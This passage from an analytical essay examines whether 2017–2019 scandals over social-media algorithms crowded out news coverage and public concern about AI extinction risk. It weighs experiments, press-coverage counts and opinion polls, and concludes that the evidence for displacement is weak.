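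Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. ChatGPT's success explains the surge in investment more simply, and it could also have caused the talk of extinction. Executives in tobacco and energy had also been prominent in debates about their own industries, where they usually played risks down. As for politicians, in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of Swoboda's colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but most of their evidence is public and easy to check.

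Critics also say that talk of extinction suits technology companies. This may be true of some, but the distraction argument can suit them too. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Facebook's parent company, Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. One of Richards's co-authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.

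### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction argument. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

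Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure "capability", but they realised that people's answers might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they therefore asked participants to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how significant it would be. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

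The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The last column is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
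| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, though only one of these is clearly different from zero. The seventh is negative. It comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points lower. We would expect a fall like this if reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the effect disappeared in the third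 experiment, which was larger, so it may well have been chance.

Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They expected the two to be about equally significant if they happened.

The article's title is a little stronger than these results. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which leaves room for a small effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

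Ratings also don't make participants choose between dangers, as an editor with one free slot must. A participant could give every danger 10 out of 10. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings, which do force a choice, in their first two experiments, but their main test of distraction uses only the ratings.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of AI hype, responded to the article by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from competition between groups that lobby governments, but said he no longer saw much evidence of that either. He thought AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, although they were reluctant to cooperate.

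### Policy, searches, followers and money

In 2023, Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was more sympathetic to the existential-risk side, examined something closer to competition between campaigns: whether AI's present harms had lost attention or resources after extinction from AI became a major topic that spring. Swoboda and colleagues use this check as evidence.

Worries about existential risk apparently had not crowded out other concerns about AI in policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The strongest evidence on the other side was the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk were related to existential risk. Grunewald argued that international summits naturally concentrate on global dangers,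 as climate summits do. That is plausible, but organising a summit on one subject still leaves a government less time for others.

Grunewald also used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches about AI ethics. But it was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender. Most of the other effects were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic.

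After the talk of extinction began, critics who focused on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Their funding did not fall either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant, and in November ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been well under way before the talk of extinction began.

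Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument. That seems fair. The biggest difficulty with the evidence is that ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms could have gained attention in 2023 and still have gained less than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction.

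### Why the years 2017 to 2019 might be different

Hoes and Gilardi asked whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, as did Grunewald. To explain what happened after 2016, we need to know whether present harms took attention from extinction, and Zhu's results are a reason not to assume the effect is the same in both directions. Participants in the Zurich experiments already thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so the headlines would have had to displace a strong and familiar worry. Fear of superintelligence may be easier to displace because it depends on something that has never happened.

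Worry about a technology may also fade without another worry displacing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to get more involved in AI governance, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They think this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have trouble connecting the danger to their own lives. If that is right, interest in the warnings of 2014 and 2015 might have declined even without the backlash against social media.

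The experiments also don't test editors' decisions about what to publish, where displacement would most likely have happened, because Hoes and Gilardi chose what each participant read. If an editor in 2018 dropped an article about superintelligence to make room for Cambridge Analytica, readers had no chance to respond to the article. Press counts are better suited to detecting this. Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce the effect of two or three years of scandals.

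Grunewald's figures come from the real world, but from a year when the public was discovering AI and could easily see bias, job losses and extinction as related problems. In 2018, Facebook's privacy failures and superintelligence may have looked like separate subjects, except to the critics who were already connecting them. If so, it would have been harder for one worry to strengthen the other.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether concern about AI's present harms crowds out concern about existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect of distraction on political agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. Hoes and Gilardi's data may already contain part of the answer. One of their groups read only about immediate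 risks, and everyone in the third experiment also rated existential risks. Their article estimates only the effects of the existential-risk headlines, but the data are public, so another researcher could work out whether reading about AI's present harms made extinction seem less likely.

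## Did press coverage of AI danger shrink as the scandals grew?

The available counts suggest that newspapers didn't print fewer warnings about AI from 2017 onwards, which is evidence against the idea that the scandals at Facebook pushed those warnings out of the news. The number of alarming articles about AI held steady or rose until at least 2018. Their share of all AI coverage fell on some measures, but that fall began before the backlash and probably happened mainly because newspapers published many more ordinary articles about AI.

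The right measure would be the number of articles about AI causing extinction or escaping human control, but nobody appears to have counted them. Researchers have instead counted references to killer robots, critical headlines, mentions of "threats" and uses of the phrase "existential risk", so their results can differ without contradicting one another.

### Before the techlash

In *The New York Times*, fear of losing control of AI was growing well before Trump's election. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than 3 million articles that the newspaper published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They paid people to mark the hopes and fears expressed in over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, with three people reading each paragraph. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control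 was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. AI coverage had also grown sharply since 2009, so the number of such articles had probably risen even faster.

These figures are based on little data. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if one of its three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were mistakes. But they found a similar rise in comments about AI on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper.

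The same readers judged two to three times as many articles optimistic about AI as pessimistic, and this ratio hardly changed over the thirty years. So even at the height of the 2014 and 2015 warnings, alarmed articles were a minority in the *Times*. Alarm was growing, though, and Fast and Horvitz report no sign of a decline by the time their data end, a few months before the techlash began.

### Robots and algorithms

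The most detailed evidence on the techlash years comes from *Robots vs algorithmes* (2022), for which the French sociologists Crépel and Cardon collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms that 47 American and British news outlets published from 2015 to 2019. The yearly number of articles grew by 163% over the period, while the same outlets' coverage of art, culture, the economy and technology stayed fairly level.

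Crépel and Cardon hand-labelled 2,000 headlines to train a program to find critical articles, meaning those with a headline that was negative about an algorithm, robot or similar system. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The program identified 2,091 critical articles, about 7.1% of the total, and this percentage was fairly stable from year to year, so criticism of AI grew roughly in step with AI coverage.

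They then sorted the critical articles into 23 themes by which words tended to appear together. The largest theme, with 22% of the articles, was web algorithms, like those behind Facebook's news feed, YouTube's recommendations and Google's search results. The future of AI came second with 18%. It included both warnings of extinction, such as an April 2016 headline in the *Express* about AI destroying humanity "within decades", and milder ones, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that AI would create a "useless class" of people. Job automation (14%), killer robots (11%) and facial recognition (10%) followed.

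The themes fell into two halves of similar size. Crépel and Cardon call one half "robots", and it includes the future of AI, killer robots and job losses. In this coverage, the machine acts on its own and its victim is usually humanity as a whole. Typical words include "humankind", "extinction", "destroy" and "enslave". Journalists also described the danger as distant, writing about "the next 50 years" or "the next century", and in one case about the next 1,000 to 10,000 years.

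Articles in the "algorithms" half describe software that people already use harming particular groups. The victims are children, women, black patients, gay people or YouTube users, and the harms include discrimination, surveillance, censorship and fake news. Journalists wrote about "this week" and "recent months". Musk is the most prominent person in the robots half. Trump, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appear in the algorithms half, as do the Senate and the FTC, because these articles usually name a culprit and often call for new rules. Crépel and Cardon describe the robot articles as prophecy and the algorithm articles as critique.

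A story about a danger decades away has no deadline, so an editor can easily hold it while Facebook is in the news and print it a month later. The scandals might therefore have delayed many warnings about AI but prevented few of them.

Crépel and Cardon also connect the two halves. Critics of algorithms mostly blame the companies, but they often add that the software is a black box that even its designers can't fully control. Crépel and Cardon see this as a remnant of the old fear of the autonomous robot. This is the strongest support for the reframing account in the press studies, but it is an interpretation, not a count. Someone who complains that nobody can explain an algorithm's decision may only want to appeal the decision.

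### How a share can fall when no articles disappear

In Crépel and Cardon's chart, the two largest themes, web algorithms and the future of AI, both held fairly steady from 2015 to 2019. According to its caption, the chart plots the number of articles, not their percentage. So the outlets published about as many critical articles on the future of AI in 2019 as in 2015. Because they were publishing far more about AI in general by then, the theme's share of AI coverage must have shrunk considerably.

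Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in 2015, of which 100 are alarming. If AI coverage then grows by 163%, as it did in Crépel and Cardon's sample, they publish 2,630 in 2019. If 100 of these are alarming, the share has fallen from 10% to 3.8%, even though the number of alarming articles is the same.

To keep the share at 10%, newspapers would have had to publish 263 alarming articles in 2019, 163 more than they did. Displacement by the techlash could explain the whole shortfall only if alarm would otherwise have grown as fast as AI coverage, and it is hard to see why it would. A story about a bank launching a chatbot, for example, adds to AI coverage without giving anyone a new reason to expect human extinction.

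The numbers are also small. Eighteen percent of 2,091 is about 376 articles in five years, or 75 a year. Across 47 outlets, that averages fewer than two critical articles per outlet per year on the future of AI. The program looked only at headlines, so it missed any article that had a neutral headline but described dangers in the text. Still, most people see the headlines, and there were never many critical ones for coverage of Facebook to displace.

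### The 2015 peak in "killer robots"

One finding seems to show that fear of AI collapsed in these years. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared four common ways of presenting AI, or frames: as a competition between countries or companies, as killer robots, as the end of human work and as an economic gold rush. It covered 7.9 million articles from American sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. The killer robots frame peaked as a share of these AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. By 2020 it was the least common of the four, at 0.2%.

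This frame is mainly about weapons. The search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but most were phrases such as "autonomous weapons", "laws of war" and "human control". Imbrie and colleagues note that the peak coincided with a busy year for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a group that wants an international ban. It was also the year of the open letter on autonomous weapons. A decline from that peak could mean less news about weapons, and would be weak evidence about coverage of superintelligence.

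The number of killer robots articles did not decline as their share did. Imbrie and colleagues counted 96 in 2020, exactly twice the average for the previous eight years. The share was low because the total number of AI articles had grown so much. Imbrie and colleagues' percentages imply that roughly 45% of the AI articles from the nine years appeared in 2020.

The timing also doesn't fit displacement. The share was already lower in 2016 than in 2015, but the techlash did not begin until the end of 2016. The share rose again in 2017, the first full year of the techlash. Imbrie and colleagues suggest it rose because of *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons that went viral that year. Musk and 115 other specialists had also made news that August when, as Nerlich recounts, they called for a ban on such weapons.

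The job-loss and competition frames also reached their highest shares in 2015. Anger at Facebook doesn't readily explain why articles about an AI race with China became a smaller share of coverage, especially since that decline started before the anger did. Growth in the number of routine articles about AI would lower all three shares at once.

About 43% of the AI articles in the sample came from three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, rather than from news organizations. *The New York Times* supplied only 3% of the AI articles but a quarter of those that used the killer robots frame. I calculate from these figures that roughly 3% of the newspaper's AI articles used the frame, compared with 0.4% of the whole sample. The share that Imbrie and colleagues report is therefore a poor guide to what a newspaper reader would have seen.

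The search was also far from complete. When Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the AI articles that seemed to have no frame, they found six that arguably had one. If that rate held across all of the roughly 122,000 such articles, the search missed around 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The database also did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*. These gaps probably did not create the 2015 peak, but they make small changes from year to year hard to trust.

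### Signs that alarm grew

Other researchers found more alarm during the techlash. In June 2023, Nerlich searched Nexis, a large news database, for English-language articles that mentioned AI and contained the phrase "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 since 2005. She dates a clear increase to around 2017, although the description of her graph puts it after 2018. On either date, the increase started during the techlash.

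She thinks the probable causes were advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about AI and algorithms. If she is right about the ethical concern, the techlash may have helped the extinction warnings instead of displacing them.

Her count may overstate the increase. "Existential risk" began as an academic term. In 2014 and 2015 newspapers were more likely to quote Hawking on "the end of the human race" or Musk on "our biggest existential threat", and a search for "existential risk" would miss those articles unless the phrase appeared elsewhere in them. Part of the later rise may be journalists adopting the term. The figures are also raw counts, so some of the increase may come from publications added to the database. British newspapers accounted for about 200 of the articles, a tenth of the total.

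*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) has better evidence, because the researchers read the articles. They found 2,485 articles mentioning artificial intelligence published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and mid-September 2018, more than half of them in *The New York Times*. They then coded the topics of a random sample of 399 articles, balanced by newspaper and year.

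The share of AI articles that discussed AI as a threat reached a record high in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The share that dealt with ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018. The total number of articles about AI was also rising, so coverage of AI as a threat grew in both number and share in the year when displacement should have been strongest.

This is the most direct evidence against displacement, but it isn't conclusive. "Threat" was a broad category, and Chuan and colleagues don't say how many of the articles in it were about human extinction. Journalists tended to be vague when they mentioned a threat to human existence, and more specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy. The early samples were also tiny. The percentages imply that only about 24 of the coded articles came from 2015, so a single article would have changed that year's share by 4 points,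 and the record may be partly due to chance.

It could easily be consistent with Crépel and Cardon's finding that the number of articles on the future of AI held steady, though the two may also seem to conflict. Crépel and Cardon found that critical articles about killer robots were concentrated in 2017 and 2018, and Chuan and colleagues might well have coded many such articles as threats.

### Did coverage dip when the scandals broke?

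The table puts the main changes in coverage next to the events of the techlash.

| Year | Events involving the platforms | Coverage of AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First report on Cambridge Analytica, in December, attracts little notice | Killer robots, job-loss and competition frames reach their highest share of AI articles (Imbrie and colleagues) |
| 2016 | Trump wins in November; journalists blame false stories on Facebook | Share of killer robots articles is already lower (Imbrie and colleagues) |
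| 2017 | Facebook, Google and Twitter testify about Russian accounts | Share of killer robots articles rises a little (Imbrie and colleagues); "existential risk" articles start to increase, by one dating (Nerlich) |
| 2018 | Cambridge Analytica scandal | Threats reach a record share in five American newspapers (Chuan and colleagues) |
| 2019 | US government announces $5 billion penalty for Facebook | Fewer critical articles on killer robots and job losses, more on facial recognition and deepfakes, steady numbers on the future of AI (Crépel and Cardon) |

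If the backlash had displaced concern about AI, coverage of AI danger should have dipped in 2017 and dipped further in 2018, but the table shows neither drop. Alarming articles still appeared during the scandals. One that Crépel and Cardon quote, published in *The Washington Post* on 6 April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, warned that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we would never escape".

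The strongest evidence for displacement comes from 2019. In Crépel and Cardon's sample, the number of critical articles about killer robots and job automation fell significantly that year, while the number about facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) rose sharply. A supporter of the displacement theory could argue that after two years of scandals, editors had come to prefer stories about privacy and misinformation.

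There are two reasons to doubt this. First, articles about web algorithms, the theme closest to the techlash, didn't increase in 2019. Second, Crépel and Cardon found that self-driving cars, voice assistants and sex robots had faded from the articles their program classed as uncritical, as well as from the critical ones. They think journalists covered the most exciting products first and lost interest when the technology failed to live up to its promises. They didn't report the same check for killer robots, so that decline could have a different cause.

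AI may also have been losing some of its novelty. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined 3,098 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. The number of articles about AI there peaked in 2018 and then started to fall. Nguyen and Hekman compare this to the earlier rise and fall of excitement about "big data". If AI coverage as a whole was falling, some decline in articles about its dangers would be unsurprising.

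The reframing explanation fits the timing only slightly better. Newspapers were already criticising web algorithms before the techlash. In May 2016, for example, *The Guardian* reported an accusation that Facebook was censoring conservatives. The number of articles about harmful algorithms then stayed fairly steady, though it should have risen sharply after 2016 if the explanation were right.

In *'Algorithmic Bias' through the Media Lens*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Oyarzun Peralta compared 187 news articles about algorithms from before and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and found no abrupt change in how journalists framed the subject. Her sample is small, and this kind of comparison would not detect a gradual change over several years.

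Nguyen and Hekman found that journalists gradually shifted from treating AI mostly as a research subject or an idea from science fiction in the early 2010s to writing about its practical effects on work, politics and daily life by 2020. Articles about regulating or governing AI increased from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. More than half of all the articles they studied mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyber-attacks and misinformation.

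This looks like reframing, but it could equally have happened because AI had become a product that people use. It also doesn't show whether extinction received less coverage, because Nguyen and Hekman left it off their list of risks, which they admit is incomplete. Anyone who relied on that list would still conclude, without evidence, that newspapers had stopped covering extinction.

### What diluted the warnings

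Business news is the simplest explanation for the falling share of alarming articles. Two-thirds of the articles that Chuan and colleagues coded dealt with business or the economy, and company representatives were by far the most common sources. In the CSET sample, the gold rush frame was the only one of the four to reach its highest share after 2015. It peaked in 2018, so journalists and publicists were writing more than ever about how much money AI would make when public anger with technology companies was at its height.

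Advances in AI also gave reporters other things to write about. In October 2017, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play Go to an exceptional standard from the rules alone. Nerlich notes that the *Financial Times* introduced this news with Musk's old remark about "summoning the demon". Such an article adds to AI coverage and repeats the warning, but a researcher who codes only the main topic would classify it as technology.

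The techlash may also have contributed to the dilution. A newspaper that hired reporters to cover Facebook would have had more people writing about algorithms, and their articles would have increased the total from which researchers calculated each topic's share. The share about extinction would then have fallen even if the number of articles about it had not, and it would be misleading to call that displacement.

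### What a decisive count would measure

The researchers who counted AI articles left out most of the scandal coverage. A report on Cambridge Analytica that mentioned neither AI nor algorithms would not be in any of their samples. Weiss-Blatt's study of companies in the news covers the scandals but leaves out most articles about AI. To test displacement properly, someone would have to count both kinds of article in the same newspapers.

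The count should cover articles mainly about AI causing extinction or escaping human control, and leave out those about weapons or lost jobs. The search should include the different phrases journalists used over the years, such as "existential threat" and "the end of the human race", and people should read the results to remove false matches. The researcher should report the number of articles and their share of everything the newspaper printed. Their share of AI articles is less informative, since a surge of press releases can prompt enough other AI articles to halve it.

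With weekly figures for each newspaper, a researcher could compare newspapers that covered Cambridge Analytica heavily with those that covered it lightly in the same week. A new book by Bostrom or a new outburst from Musk would reach all the newspapers at once, so it would not distort the comparison much. If the newspapers with the most scandal coverage consistently ran the fewest warnings about AI, that would be good evidence of displacement. Coverage in the following weeks would show whether editors had dropped the AI articles or only postponed them.

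The main obstacle is that there are so few articles. Crépel and Cardon's sample has 75 critical articles a year on the future of AI across all 47 outlets, or just under 6 every four weeks. If a scandal cut this by 40% for a month, which would be a very large effect, the expected number would fall to about 3.5. But if such articles appear at random times, 3 or fewer would appear in about one month in six even without a scandal. Even severe displacement could therefore pass unnoticed in a single month. To have a reasonable chance of finding it, a researcher would have to pool many scandals or search whole articles and not just headlines.

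## Did the public worry less about AI, or rank other harms higher?

Polls give no good evidence that Americans became less afraid of AI during the techlash. Only one pollster asked about a threat to human existence in the same words before and after the techlash, and it found more worry the second time. In June 2018, Americans rated surveillance, fake content, cyber-attacks and data privacy as more pressing than the dangers closest to Hawking's and Musk's warnings. But the gaps were small, and nobody had asked the same questions before the scandals, so we can't tell whether the scandals caused the gaps.

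### Five polls on AI as a threat

Monmouth University Poll's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports a telephone survey of 1,005 American adults in spring 2015, soon after the warnings about AI. It found that 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. Worry was much more common among people who had not gone beyond high school (54%) than among college graduates (28%). Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and how much people had heard made little difference to how worried they were. If news about AI had not created most of the worry, less news might not have reduced it much.

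Three other pollsters asked about the danger during the techlash. Morning Consult, a polling company, released a survey of 2,200 Americans in April 2017 (Scherer, 2017, *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*). The Brookings Institution, a think tank, collected 1,535 responses in 2018, which the research group AI Impacts summarises in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). ScottRasmussen.com and HarrisX polled 1,004 registered voters in April 2019 (ScottRasmussen.com and HarrisX, 2019, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat*). Monmouth repeated its 2015 question with 805 adults in January 2023 (Monmouth University Poll, 2023).

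| Poll | Question | Worried, or saw a threat | Not worried, or saw none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, 2015 | How worried are you that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 44% | 55% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 (Scherer) | Do you agree or disagree that AI is "humanity's greatest existential threat"? | 50% | 31% |
| Brookings, 2018 (AI Impacts) | Is AI a threat to humans? (summary of the question) | 32% | 24% |
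| HarrisX, 2019 | Is AI a threat to the human race? (summary; answers ran from "Very Serious" to none at all) | 57% | 43% |
| Monmouth University Poll, 2023 | Same as in 2015 | 55% | 44% |

The Brookings and HarrisX results may not reflect different opinions, even though worry appeared to collapse in the year of Cambridge Analytica and then recover, as displacement would predict. In the Brookings survey, 44% of respondents gave neither answer, while everyone in the HarrisX poll took a side. Among the Brookings respondents who did take a side, 57% saw AI as a threat, the same share as in the HarrisX poll. The apparent jump of 25 points could come entirely from how the pollsters handled people who were unsure.

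A different problem with the Morning Consult question is that people tend to agree with statements a pollster puts to them, especially on subjects they know little about. Of these respondents, 48% had heard little or nothing about AI. Calling AI humanity's *greatest* existential threat goes much further than being somewhat worried about it, yet more people agreed with that statement in 2017 than were worried in 2015. Only 38% of respondents in the 2017 poll called AI unsafe, so at least 12% agreed that it was the greatest threat to humanity's existence without calling it unsafe.

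### What happened between 2015 and 2023

Only the two Monmouth polls used the same question before and after the techlash. From 2015 to 2023, the share of respondents who were worried rose by 11 points, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, which give a margin of about 6.5 points for the change, so the rise in worry is unlikely to be due to chance.

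But Monmouth has no figures for the years between, so its two results fit several histories. Worry could have risen steadily, or stayed at 44% until OpenAI released ChatGPT, two months before the second poll. It could also have fallen to 30% in 2018 and then risen again, in which case the techlash might have displaced it for a while.

ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the rise, since 60% of respondents in 2023 had heard of it or similar products. Still, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were again about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. ChatGPT could have frightened both groups, but the poll does not directly support the idea that people became worried by following the news.

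In HarrisX polls taken during the techlash, the share of voters who saw AI as a threat was three points higher in April 2019 than in November 2018. KREM's local news report, *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*, made the rise its headline, but two polls of about 1,000 people can easily differ by that much by chance. The more useful result is that more than half of voters saw AI as a threat in both polls, after two years of scandals at Facebook. Without an earlier HarrisX poll, we don't know whether the share was even higher in 2016.

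Anger at technology companies could also have made people more afraid of AI. The sociologist Karla Erickson argued this when Grinnell College published a poll on attitudes to AI, saying that the "techlash" applied to new AI as well as to existing technologies. If she is right, we might expect general pessimism about AI to have grown between the Monmouth polls, but it hardly changed. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%. The share who expected it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and people's quality of life from 54% to 56%. Fear for humanity's survival rose while these other views stayed almost the same, which a general loss of trust in technology does not easily explain.

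### Which AI problems seemed most pressing in June 2018

The most detailed survey from the techlash years took place about three months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. Each respondent read about five problems drawn at random from a list of 13, so between 700 and 810 people rated each one. Respondents estimated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. They also rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage each problem carefully.

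The table lists the problems in order of worldwide likelihood multiplied by importance, the method Zhang and Dafoe used to rank them.

| Problem | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Cyber-attacks | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 |
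| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
| Unemployment caused by automation | 62% | 65% | 2.50 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 |
| Diagnosis of disease | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Safety of self-driving vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

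"Value alignment" means making sure AI systems act in line with human values. The description covered machines that could unintentionally go against their users' values, for example by physically harming people, which is a mild version of the danger from a misspecified objective. Value alignment came fifth worldwide and seventh for the United States. "Failure of critical AI systems" was closer to an existential catastrophe, since its description included accidents in military systems or infrastructure that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. It came last on both lists.

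Americans considered all 13 problems important, with average scores between 2.47 and 2.62. Value alignment scored slightly higher for importance than fake and harmful content, although the difference is too small to mean much. It ranked lower overall because people thought it less likely to affect many people within ten years, so the lower rank doesn't show that they had stopped caring about it.

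The ranking method also works against rare catastrophes. Respondents rated the failure of critical systems as less important than value alignment, although a failure that killed a tenth of humanity would obviously be worse. Zhang and Dafoe think people gave outcomes lower importance scores when they seemed unlikely. If so, multiplying importance by likelihood counts likelihood twice. The double counting did not determine which issue ranked last, since the failure of critical systems also had the lowest score for importance alone.

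News coverage may help explain the ranking. In a later paper on the same survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) note that the media were covering the top four problems widely at the time. A preference for present harms over future ones explains the ranking less well, because courts were already using algorithms to help decide sentences and parole, yet bias in criminal justice ranked second from bottom, well below value alignment.

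The survey can't show that the scandals changed anyone's priorities, because Americans might have put privacy and hacking at the top in 2014 too. Testing for displacement would require the same 13 ratings from before the techlash, but Zhang and Dafoe asked these questions only once.

Their results give some reason to doubt that worry about one problem used up worry about others. Different groups disagreed more about how important the problems were in general than about which ones mattered most. Among people over 73, 85% considered each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. The differences between problems were much smaller, from 53% for the failure of critical systems to 64% for data privacy. This looks more like a general tendency to be worried or relaxed about AI than a fixed supply of worry that Facebook could use up. However, as in the Zurich experiments, participants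 rated the problems without having to choose between them.

### Fear of AI beyond the next ten years

The ranking also depended on a deadline, so someone who expected AI to destroy humanity in 2060 could truthfully have said that it was unlikely to affect many people by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe found more alarm when they asked a question without a deadline. They asked respondents to suppose that researchers one day developed "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Twelve percent expected its long-run effect on humanity to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 22% thought it would be bad on balance, while 27% expected it to be good or extremely good.

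In mid-2018, with Facebook constantly in the news, about one American in eight (12%) still chose the most pessimistic answer available. That answer included the word "possibly" and covered disasters other than extinction, so the 12% is not quite the share who expected extinction.

Respondents also rated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks, again over the next ten years. They rated harmful consequences of AI and of synthetic biology least likely, at 45% each, and natural disasters most likely, at 69%. On expected impact, AI scored 2.29 out of 4, lower than every risk except the failure to address climate change. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans either did not see AI as a serious global risk or expected the harm to come later. The second explanation fits the 12% better. It is also compatible with respondents' forecast of a 54% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2028, since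 they could still expect the worst effects to take longer.

The percentages themselves are not very reliable. Taken literally, respondents' answers imply that about eight of the 15 risks would each seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe think people may have been drawn to the middle of the scale (40–60%). The order of the risks is probably more reliable.

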